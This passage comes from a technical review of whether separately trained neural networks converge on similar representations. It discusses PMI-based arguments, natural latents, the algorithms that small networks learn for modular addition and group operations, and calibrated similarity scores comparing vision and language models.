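The last assumption would fail if, for example, rain and umbrellas occurred together more often than either recurred. Their PMI with each other would then exceed each one's PMI with itself, and no two vectors can have such dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, roughly meaning that the PMI of different events varies little from pair to pair. They call this condition "somewhat strict" but note that networks could converge without matching PMI exactly.

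The first assumption is the least realistic. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates it as a process that generates every modality from one hidden space, and notes that most methods for aligning representations implicitly assume that learning reverses this process.

The result also covers only statistics of pairs, while most language models learn by predicting tokens rather than comparing pairs. To check the idea on real data, Huh and colleagues derived a map of colours from how often they appear near each other in small photographs, and two more from the embeddings of 20 colour words in language models. All three roughly matched a standard map of human colour perception. One of the language models had learned by predicting missing words, which suggests that the pattern extends beyond contrastive learners. But colour is an easy case because three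 numbers can describe it.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. The PMI result partly answers this objection by giving a definite kernel for representations to converge to, at least in the idealised world.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

An argument similar to the one from tasks appeared earlier in neuroscience. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) sought to explain why networks trained to recognise objects are good at predicting activity in the primate visual cortex, although they were not trained on neural data. They proposed the contravariance principle, which states that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and that any two of those solutions are likely to be more similar. For example, far fewer networks can sort real photographs into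 1,000 categories than can tell two geometric shapes apart on a grey background.

Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. By this definition, a harder task can't have more solutions than an easier one, but its solutions could still differ widely. Cao and Yamins picture a landscape in which height stands for performance. Any successful system must end up near the peak if there is only one, but if there are many distant peaks, the one it reaches depends largely on chance events in its history. The landscape's shape also depends on the type of architecture, which they hold fixed.

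*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns a version of the principle into theorems. One theorem assumes two networks whose activations match up to a linear map and a shift in two successive layers. Between those layers, ReLU puts a kink in each neuron's response at the point where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so the neurons whose kinks affect the next layer must match one to one between the networks. If the task requires at least 60 such neurons, the theorem guarantees counterparts for at least 60 percent of the neurons in a layer of 100, but only 6 percent in a layer of 1,000.

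Another theorem shows that if two minimal networks (networks with no redundant neurons) match at the last layer, they also match at every earlier layer, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains are close enough to minimal, and whether training leads networks towards these exceptional weights. In transformers, the one-to-one matching applies to feed-forward neurons but not to the residual stream.

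Two networks can have matching neurons and still represent the same inputs at different distances from each other. Suppose one network has a single neuron for fur and another, otherwise identical, has three copies of it. If a dog and an empty field differ only in the fur neuron's activation and are 5 apart in the first network, they are 8.66 apart in the second. The distance between a car and the field is the same in both networks because neither has fur.

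These theorems and the capacity argument lead to different predictions about how network size affects convergence. The theorems are strongest for networks barely large enough for their task, because spare neurons leave room for variation. Huh and colleagues expect the most agreement among the largest networks, so their argument requires the simplicity bias to outweigh the variation that extra capacity allows.

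### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis claims that the world is structured so that small summaries capture most of what matters about large systems, and that many kinds of minds will learn the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, illustrates the reasoning with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise washes out such small effects before they reach the mouse. An animal with quite different goals would find the same summary useful.

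*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of this precise. A natural latent is a hidden variable, something a model uses to explain its observations, that meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once we know the variable, we can learn nothing more about one part of the system from another. The second, redundancy, is that we can work out the variable from any one part alone.

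The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk. The bias of a die is another example, if the two parts are two batches of 500 rolls. The outcome of the first roll does not meet both conditions, because we cannot infer it from the second batch.

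Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of a system, and the hidden variables in each of their models account for all the dependence between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, meaning its value can also be learned from either part alone, then its value follows from Bob's variables, whatever those are. This is because anything we can learn from either part alone is information the parts share, and Bob's variables must account for all of it. Only natural latents are guaranteed to follow from Bob's variables in this way.

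The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. After seeing one batch, she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

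The guarantee does not ensure that a neural network has a feature for a natural latent, even if the network contains the latent's information. Similarly, if Bob tracked every molecule in one chunk of gas, he could calculate the temperature from his variables, but none of them would be the temperature. The guarantee also may not apply, since many systems have no natural latent and two networks may not make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that connect the parts, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

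### Different senses

Networks can't converge on representations of information that only one of them receives. Huh and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech and that a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. If only the first learned the concept of blue, we would probably not count this as evidence against natural abstractions, because the cause is obvious. But the example does show that any prediction of convergence has to specify what the systems can observe.

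Partial information can still produce partial agreement. In the example with rain, suppose the narrator uses "wet" for both rain and umbrellas. Merging their rows and columns gives 14 pairs of wet with wet and leaves the PMI of wet and beach at −2. The learner trained on words places wet and beach 2.37 apart, close to the 2.41 between rain and beach in the pictures, but it cannot distinguish rain from umbrellas. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two modalities share limits how well their representations can align, and found that longer captions made language models agree more with vision models.

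### Shared architecture and shared data

Networks may also develop similar representations because people build and train them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models, with random weights, were more similar to each other than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data, not to a common model of reality. An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so high similarity scores are possible without such knowledge. Trained networks may still be similar for a different reason, because training could replace one source of similarity with another.

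*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text from left to right with one that reads in both directions. On one similarity score, the three were more like each other than like the fourth, regardless of which organisation had trained them. A score based on nearest neighbours did not separate the groups. The results are weak evidence that architecture affects representations, because there were only four models and architecture was tied to training objective.

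The argument that shared data explains convergence is harder to separate from the hypothesis itself. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that even a dataset of everything would contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments built on human theories. But data are also evidence about the world, and the PMI result is compatible with either view. Huh and colleagues note that an "event" in their proof can be a label for observations, without any physical meaning.

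Landau and Keren distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks converge on the statistical structure behind their observations, with shared data as part of the explanation. The ambitious reading is that networks are recovering the structure of reality, which makes shared data a rival explanation for the convergence. If photographers avoided the rain, every network trained on their pictures would learn the same distorted statistics. Agreement between networks whose data were collected with different instruments and selected in different ways would therefore be better evidence for the ambitious reading.

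### Same behaviour, different structure

A more general objection, which Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) examines a simple case, the linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one table of weights and reconstructs it with another. Because the second table can undo a stretch of the compressed space, the task does not determine the distances between compressed inputs. According to a theorem in the paper, the training procedure determines these distances by selecting which stretched version the network learns.

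Convergence remains possible despite this objection, but an argument from tasks alone is not enough to establish it. Much depends on whether training procedures share a bias towards the same solution.

### Linear structure in the data

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that what networks have in common is the relationship between objects and their attributes. Their model uses the linear representation hypothesis, with attributes as the features, and adds noise. Which attributes are present depends only on the input, while their directions and strengths depend on the network.

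This model can explain why networks might agree on nearest neighbours but not on the whole layout. Suppose each input has ten equally strong attributes. Two inputs that share eight have a similarity of about 0.8, two that share one have 0.1, and two that share none have 0. If noise and overlapping directions shift each value by up to 0.1, the first pair remains close in every network, but networks may disagree about which of the other two pairs is more similar.

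Bangachev and colleagues found support for each part of the model. Vision and language models often matched better after sparse autoencoders transformed their activations. Subtracting each network's average activation and rescaling the result also improved alignment. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and their disagreement shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would.

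The effect of word frequency is hard to explain by shared architecture alone, because a network uses the same architecture for rare and common words. Shared data could explain it, since both networks will have been trained on many examples of the common words. The model also assumes that every network picks out the same attributes, which is the claim of feature universality. The model therefore explains how shared features would make representations similar, but not why separately trained networks would have the same features.

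## Small networks trained on arithmetic, where the algorithm can be read off

It is easier to check whether separately trained networks learn the same features when we know which features their task calls for. Arithmetic with small numbers nearly meets this condition. The task may have only a few thousand possible inputs, its mathematics is well understood, and a network with one or two layers can learn it perfectly. Researchers can work out much of the network's algorithm from its weights and activations, then train hundreds more networks from different random seeds and see whether they use the same algorithm.

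The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 8 + 6 is 2, because 14 is two more than 12. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. Most experiments use a prime modulus, such as 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs. The network starts with no information about the numerical order of its inputs. Each number is a separate symbol with its own list of adjustable values, called its embedding.

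### The Clock algorithm

Trained networks often arrange the embeddings in circles, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies of the task. Neel Nanda and colleagues described an algorithm that uses these circles, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues named it the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

Modulo 12, each number is 30° further round the circle than the last, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the angle of 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so to add angles A and B it has to multiply:

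cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The score for a candidate answer at angle C is cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches the sum.

Neighbouring numbers could be 150° apart instead of 30°. Then 8 is at 120° and 6 is at 180°, and their angles add up to 300°, which is again the angle of 2. The twelve numbers go round the circle five times, so this circle has a frequency of 5. Networks typically use several circles with different frequencies.

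### The Pizza algorithm

Transformers can multiply by using attention, the step that combines information from different tokens with weights computed from those tokens. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention weights, which can only add the two embeddings together at this step. These networks learned a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which begins by averaging the two vectors:

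average = cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

The average points in the direction (A + B)/2, or the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The size of that factor is its length. The following sums all equal 2 modulo 12:

| Sum | Direction of the average | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | None | 0 |

Since 30° and 210° are opposite directions, the first three averages lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the area around it looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network then has to double the angle, so that both ends of the line give the same answer. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for these networks, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is

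|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the length of the average, so the signal is weak when a and b are far apart on the circle and vanishes when they are exactly opposite. The averages for 10 + 4 and 1 + 7 are both at the centre, although the answers are 2 and 8. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close.

Using several frequencies repairs this weakness, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, the main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44, modulo 59. For two numbers that differ by 26, the signal is at 3 percent of its full strength on the first circle, 53 percent on the second and 34 percent on the third. Accuracy fell to 32.8 percent when the researchers removed all but one circle from the embeddings, but was 91.4 percent with three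 circles. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. The Clock dominated when the share of ordinary attention was above a certain threshold, and the Pizza dominated below it. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Their explanation is that attention makes multiplication easy, while extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

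These results cover only networks that passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The test was passed by 34 percent of one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two, three or four layers. Some of the rest had embeddings that lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future study. The Clock and the Pizza may therefore not be the only solutions, even for this simple task.

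### One family of solutions, different members

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the question from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called S₅. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Modular addition is the special case in which the operations are rotations of a clock hand.

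Mathematicians analyse groups using irreducible representations, or irreps (which are unrelated to representations in the sense of activations). An irrep assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. An irrep can't be broken down into smaller ones. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irrep made of rotation matrices. The irreps of S₅ include a "sign" irrep, which assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and a "standard" irrep of 4 × 4 matrices.

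Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. The sum of the diagonal entries of the final product is highest for the correct answer. In modular addition, this sum is 2 cos(A + B − C), twice the Clock's score.

They trained transformers and simpler feed-forward networks on seven groups, with four seeds each. The irreps a network used explained, on average, between 94 and 100 percent of the variance in its embeddings, depending on the group and architecture. But when they trained 50 feed-forward networks on S₅, changing only the seed, the networks used different irreps and different numbers of them. Most often a network used two, typically the sign and standard irreps, and no network used the six-dimensional one.

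Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks showed weak but not strong universality, because they all used solutions from one family but differed in which ones they used.

### Disputes over what the family is

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. It found neurons that test simple facts about the answer. For example, one kind of neuron has two inputs that cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement sends item 1 to position 5. The 24 rearrangements that do this form a coset, a smaller group shifted by a fixed operation. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of item and position, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

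Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and the networks' error fell. The coset account, unlike the matrix account, predicts this because a neuron then responds whenever its inputs fail to cancel, whether their sum is positive or negative.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both groups had found real properties of individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. They tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above zero for any of 100 networks trained on S₅. Their own explanation, which combines irreps with cosets, guaranteed at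 least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks but left roughly half unexplained.

The coset explanation could still be partly right, since a poor guarantee may come from an overly cautious proof. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm and got similar results, so such results are only weak evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

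Their explanation also makes the choice of irreps look less arbitrary. A complete circuit for the standard irrep needs at least 25 neurons, but one for another irrep of the same dimension needs 100. Ranking the irreps by the size of the structure each circuit needs gives the same order that Chughtai and colleagues had observed for how often networks learn them. The seed still affects which irreps a network learns, but some are predictably more likely than others.

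More recent work covers more groups. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) calculates in advance the smallest subspace a network needs for each of twelve groups, then restricts networks to it. On two of the groups, ordinary networks failed to generalise within 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, while restricted networks generalised after 700 and 304. On a group where no single irrep distinguishes all the elements, networks generalised only when given a set of irreps that together distinguish them. This is good evidence that the irreps matter for learning the task, but the researchers chose the subspaces, so these runs do not show which irreps unrestricted networks would use. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses mathematical proof to address whether networks learn a group's irreps.

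### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and related solutions are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a number modulo 12 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 8 + 6 = 14, both remainders are 2. The first narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second narrows it to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer is 2.

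Each list is a coset, which a circle can represent. At frequency 4, neighbouring numbers are 120° apart, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 land on the same point. A neuron tuned to that point responds equally to all four.

This fails for a prime modulus such as 13, which has no smaller factors. At frequency 4, neighbouring numbers are about 111° apart, and three steps fall 28° short of a full circle. A neuron tuned to 2 therefore responds most to 2, a little less to 5 and 12, less again to 8 and 9, only weakly to 6 and 11, and not at all to the other numbers. The seven numbers that activate it form a sequence in steps of three, wrapping around after 12: 6, 9, 12, 2, 5, 8, 11. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

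One approximate coset leaves several plausible answers, but adding scores from a second frequency separates them. If the correct answer is 2, the scores at frequencies 4 and 3 are:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 4 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | −0.35 | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.75 | −0.97 | −1.72 |
| 5 or 12 | 0.89 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 or 11 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
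| 7 or 10 | −0.97 | 0.57 | −0.40 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.57 | −0.75 | −0.18 |

With frequency 4 alone, the correct answer leads its closest rival by 0.11. With both, it leads by 0.99.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose we choose frequencies at random and want at least a 50% chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. By their formula, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and eight for 5,900.

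To test the account, they trained feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers across many moduli and training settings. First-layer neurons closely followed sine waves, and in many networks, replacing neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, every architecture favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

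The account's main weakness is its broad central concept, the approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on which a sine wave is positive always form an approximate coset, so finding that neurons activate on approximate cosets adds little to finding that they compute sine waves. The account also does little to explain how a network combines the waves, which is where the Clock and the Pizza were supposed to differ.

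McCracken and colleagues tested their universality claim only on modular addition, and their conjecture about other groups relies on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits. Even within modular addition, one-layer networks without learned embeddings are an exception. They use every available frequency, about 30 for a modulus of 59. Adding either learned embeddings or more layers reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

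### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, including the two transformers that supposedly learn the Clock and the Pizza. In both transformers, the first-layer neurons for a given frequency usually arranged the inputs in a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm would. The same was true of a trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in practice.

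This considerably weakens the best-known counterexample to universality, but the two transformers still differed on both measures that Zhong and colleagues had used to tell the algorithms apart, and strongly on one, although neither measure separated every network. Some neurons in the transformer with ordinary attention also partly computed waves in a + b, as the Clock would require.

One of the other architectures keeps the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of adding them. Its first layer arranges the inputs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where 8 + 6 and 6 + 8 are different points rather than the same point as on the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as universality too, because a linear map can flatten the torus into the disc. But no map can turn the disc back into the torus, so the two would not count as the same under the common standard that requires an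 invertible linear map.

### From arithmetic to language models

Whether these networks are universal therefore depends on the level of description. Most of the networks researchers have decoded combine several waves, or several irreps, so that the correct answer gets the highest total. They differ in which waves they use, how many they use, and to some extent how they combine them.

Some of these differences may be specific to the task. When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by 3 turns each correct sum into another correct sum and permutes the frequencies. No frequency is therefore better than any other, and chance determines which ones a network learns. Features of language are rarely interchangeable in this way, so results from modular addition may understate how often language models learn the same individual features.

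Evidence from small arithmetic networks probably overstates how often language models learn the same algorithm. Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle suggests that a small network that must get every sum right has few compact solutions. Predicting text seldom requires an exact answer, so many approximations may work about equally well. Researchers also chose arithmetic because its mathematics suggested what to look for, and algorithms that nobody anticipated are harder to recognise.

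A large language model can also reuse methods it learned for other purposes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. We might have expected it to use something like the Clock instead, because the question amounts to 8 + 6 modulo 12 and the model represents the months in a circle.

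Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In over 60 percent of cases, copying in the other direction made the model output the ordinary sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. The same 28 neurons helped add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

Llama uses waves for the addition, but their periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and not 12. Its activations for the word "August" contain the circle of months, but it does not use that circle to calculate the sum. Finding the same geometry in a toy network and a language model therefore does not prove that they share an algorithm. Llama had already learned ordinary addition and could apply it to months, whereas a network trained only on sums modulo 12 has no such method to reuse.

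## Similarity scores between whole representations

Large networks are too complicated for anyone to write down their full algorithms and compare them. Researchers can instead run the same inputs through two networks and calculate how similarly the networks' representations arrange those inputs. They don't have to guess which features the networks have learned, and they can compare an image model with a language model by giving pictures to one and the pictures' captions to the other.

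The debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis relies mostly on two such scores, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and centered kernel alignment (CKA).

### How the two scores work

To calculate mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, we list the k inputs closest to each input in network A, do the same in network B, and count how many inputs appear on both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

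Here n is the number of inputs, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for input i. A picture and its caption count as one input.

Suppose an image model and a language model each place five captioned photographs along a line:

| | Wolf | Husky | Poodle | Sheep | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Language model | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The image model puts the husky beside the wolf and the poodle beside the sheep, which look alike. The language model puts the two dogs together. With k = 2, the lists are:

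| Photograph | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Husky, poodle | Poodle, husky | 1 |
| Husky | Wolf, poodle | Poodle, wolf | 1 |
| Poodle | Sheep, husky | Husky, wolf | 0.5 |
| Sheep | Poodle, tractor | Tractor, wolf | 0.5 |
| Tractor | Sheep, poodle | Sheep, wolf | 0.5 |

The average is 0.7, but random lists would already overlap by k/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here. With k = 1, only the tractor has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 0.2, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. The two models agree on rough groups but mostly not on nearest neighbours.

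CKA uses every pair of inputs. We subtract each network's average activation and then calculate its kernel, the table of dot products between inputs. If the two kernels are K and L,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. CKA is 1 if one representation is a rotated copy of the other, possibly enlarged or shrunk as a whole. In the example each photograph has a single coordinate, and CKA is then the squared correlation between the two rows of positions, or 0.68. It is this high mainly because both models put the tractor at one end and the husky at or near the other. Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores such long distances, while CKA gives them a lot of weight.

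### The first measurements on images and captions

Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k = 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest overlap. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The overlap reached only 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average, while chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

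They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict for this purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. When they restricted CKA to near neighbours, the trend became clearer as they included fewer neighbours. The argument is reasonable, but the original evidence for convergence still depended on a score they chose after CKA had shown little.

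### Comparing scores with shuffled captions

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić point out two reasons why raw similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models' representations don't converge.

The first is width. When a layer has many dimensions and there are few inputs, chance correlations between dimensions add up, so unrelated representations can have a high CKA. If two unrelated layers each spread their activity evenly over 50 dimensions, their expected CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.05, but with 500 dimensions it is about 0.49. Width does not affect the chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap, which is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs.

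The second is depth. Comparing every layer of a 24-layer network with every layer of a 32-layer network gives 768 scores, and the highest will exceed the average partly by luck. This effect tends to be larger for deeper networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores to expect from unrelated data. The threshold c is a score that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is

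(s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the original score. Anything below the threshold counts as zero. For example, a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no agreement after calibration. The models therefore seemed to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Comparisons between video and text gave similar results.

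Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Their results remove much of the evidence for global convergence but do not rule it out.

### Enlarging the comparison set

With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour in both the image model and the language model may be the only other car. In a large collection, the image model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make, and these are usually different items.

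They kept the original 1,024 captioned images as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, of up to 15 million items. They used the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Neighbours counted | Overlap among 1,024 items | Overlap among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, because a random match among 15 million items is very unlikely. But Koepke and colleagues argue that convergence requires more than above-chance overlap, since identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Pairs of models from the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the collapse does not happen with every pair of networks.

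When k stayed at 1 percent of the collection's size, agreement between images and text remained stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 percent, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration in the earlier result was agreement about fairly broad groups. With a million items, the link between agreement and language-model strength disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1 percent of the collection.

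Koepke and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs with detailed captions written by another model. On CKA, image and language models agreed 83 to 92 percent as much as two vision models did. On a rank correlation of all pairwise distances, they agreed only 51 to 58 percent as much, and captions longer than 100 to 250 words didn't help. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share coarse categories but organise the details differently. However, the rank correlation within single ImageNet categories was 77 to 85 percent of the vision-only level, higher than over the whole set, which fits this conclusion less well.

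### Does the trend continue in newer models?

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models in the original setup. When they measured capability with tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic, recent models did not continue the upward trend. The trend partly continued when they used a test of everyday common sense.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) attributes the weak trend partly to Wikipedia's short and noisy captions. Across 21 language models, overlap with a vision model correlated with general knowledge at 0.46 on the Wikipedia images and at 0.66 on images with careful human descriptions. Shortening these descriptions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59, so the quality of the text seems to matter more than its length. Mathematical ability still did not correlate significantly with overlap.

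These measurements used 1,024 items and k = 10, so they measure the same coarse agreement as before and don't resolve the objection about fine detail. The highest overlap between image and language models was just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same modality.

Factors other than size also raise agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters that learns by predicting representations instead of words. Its alignment score with vision models was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model several hundred times larger. The small model learned from text that accompanied 940 million web images, so its training data may explain some of its advantage.

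### Shared links without shared distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a score that is global but ignores distances.

The score uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. For the five photographs, each tree simply joins neighbours along the line:

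- Image model: wolf–husky, husky–poodle, poodle–sheep, sheep–tractor
- Language model: husky–poodle, poodle–wolf, wolf–sheep, sheep–tractor

Two of the four links appear in both trees, so the overlap is 0.5. Shuffling the captions would give 0.4 on average.

After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models that Gröger et al. used, and it generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

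They then put both models' distances on a common scale and gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. At one setting, a 10 percent difference in length reduced a link's weight to 0.39, and tree overlap fell to 35 percent of its original value. At a setting ten times stricter, tree overlap fell to 5.5 percent. Nearest-neighbour overlap fell almost as much at both settings. Some decline is inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, but the rise in scores with model size also flattened, which is more informative. It suggests that larger models agree more about which inputs are related without agreeing much more about the distances.

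### Why the studies disagree

*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026, argues that these studies tested claims of different strength. If two networks agree on every distance, they must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every neighbour list and spanning tree, but networks can agree on these weaker properties without agreeing on the distances. The Platonic hypothesis makes one of the stronger claims, but its main evidence is nearest-neighbour overlap, which is one of the weaker forms of agreement.

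The study also found that part of each later result comes from the method. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind. Tree overlap is therefore largely another measure of nearest-neighbour overlap, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between the two scores. The remaining links usually matched more often than expected by chance, but it is unclear whether their overlap rises with model size.

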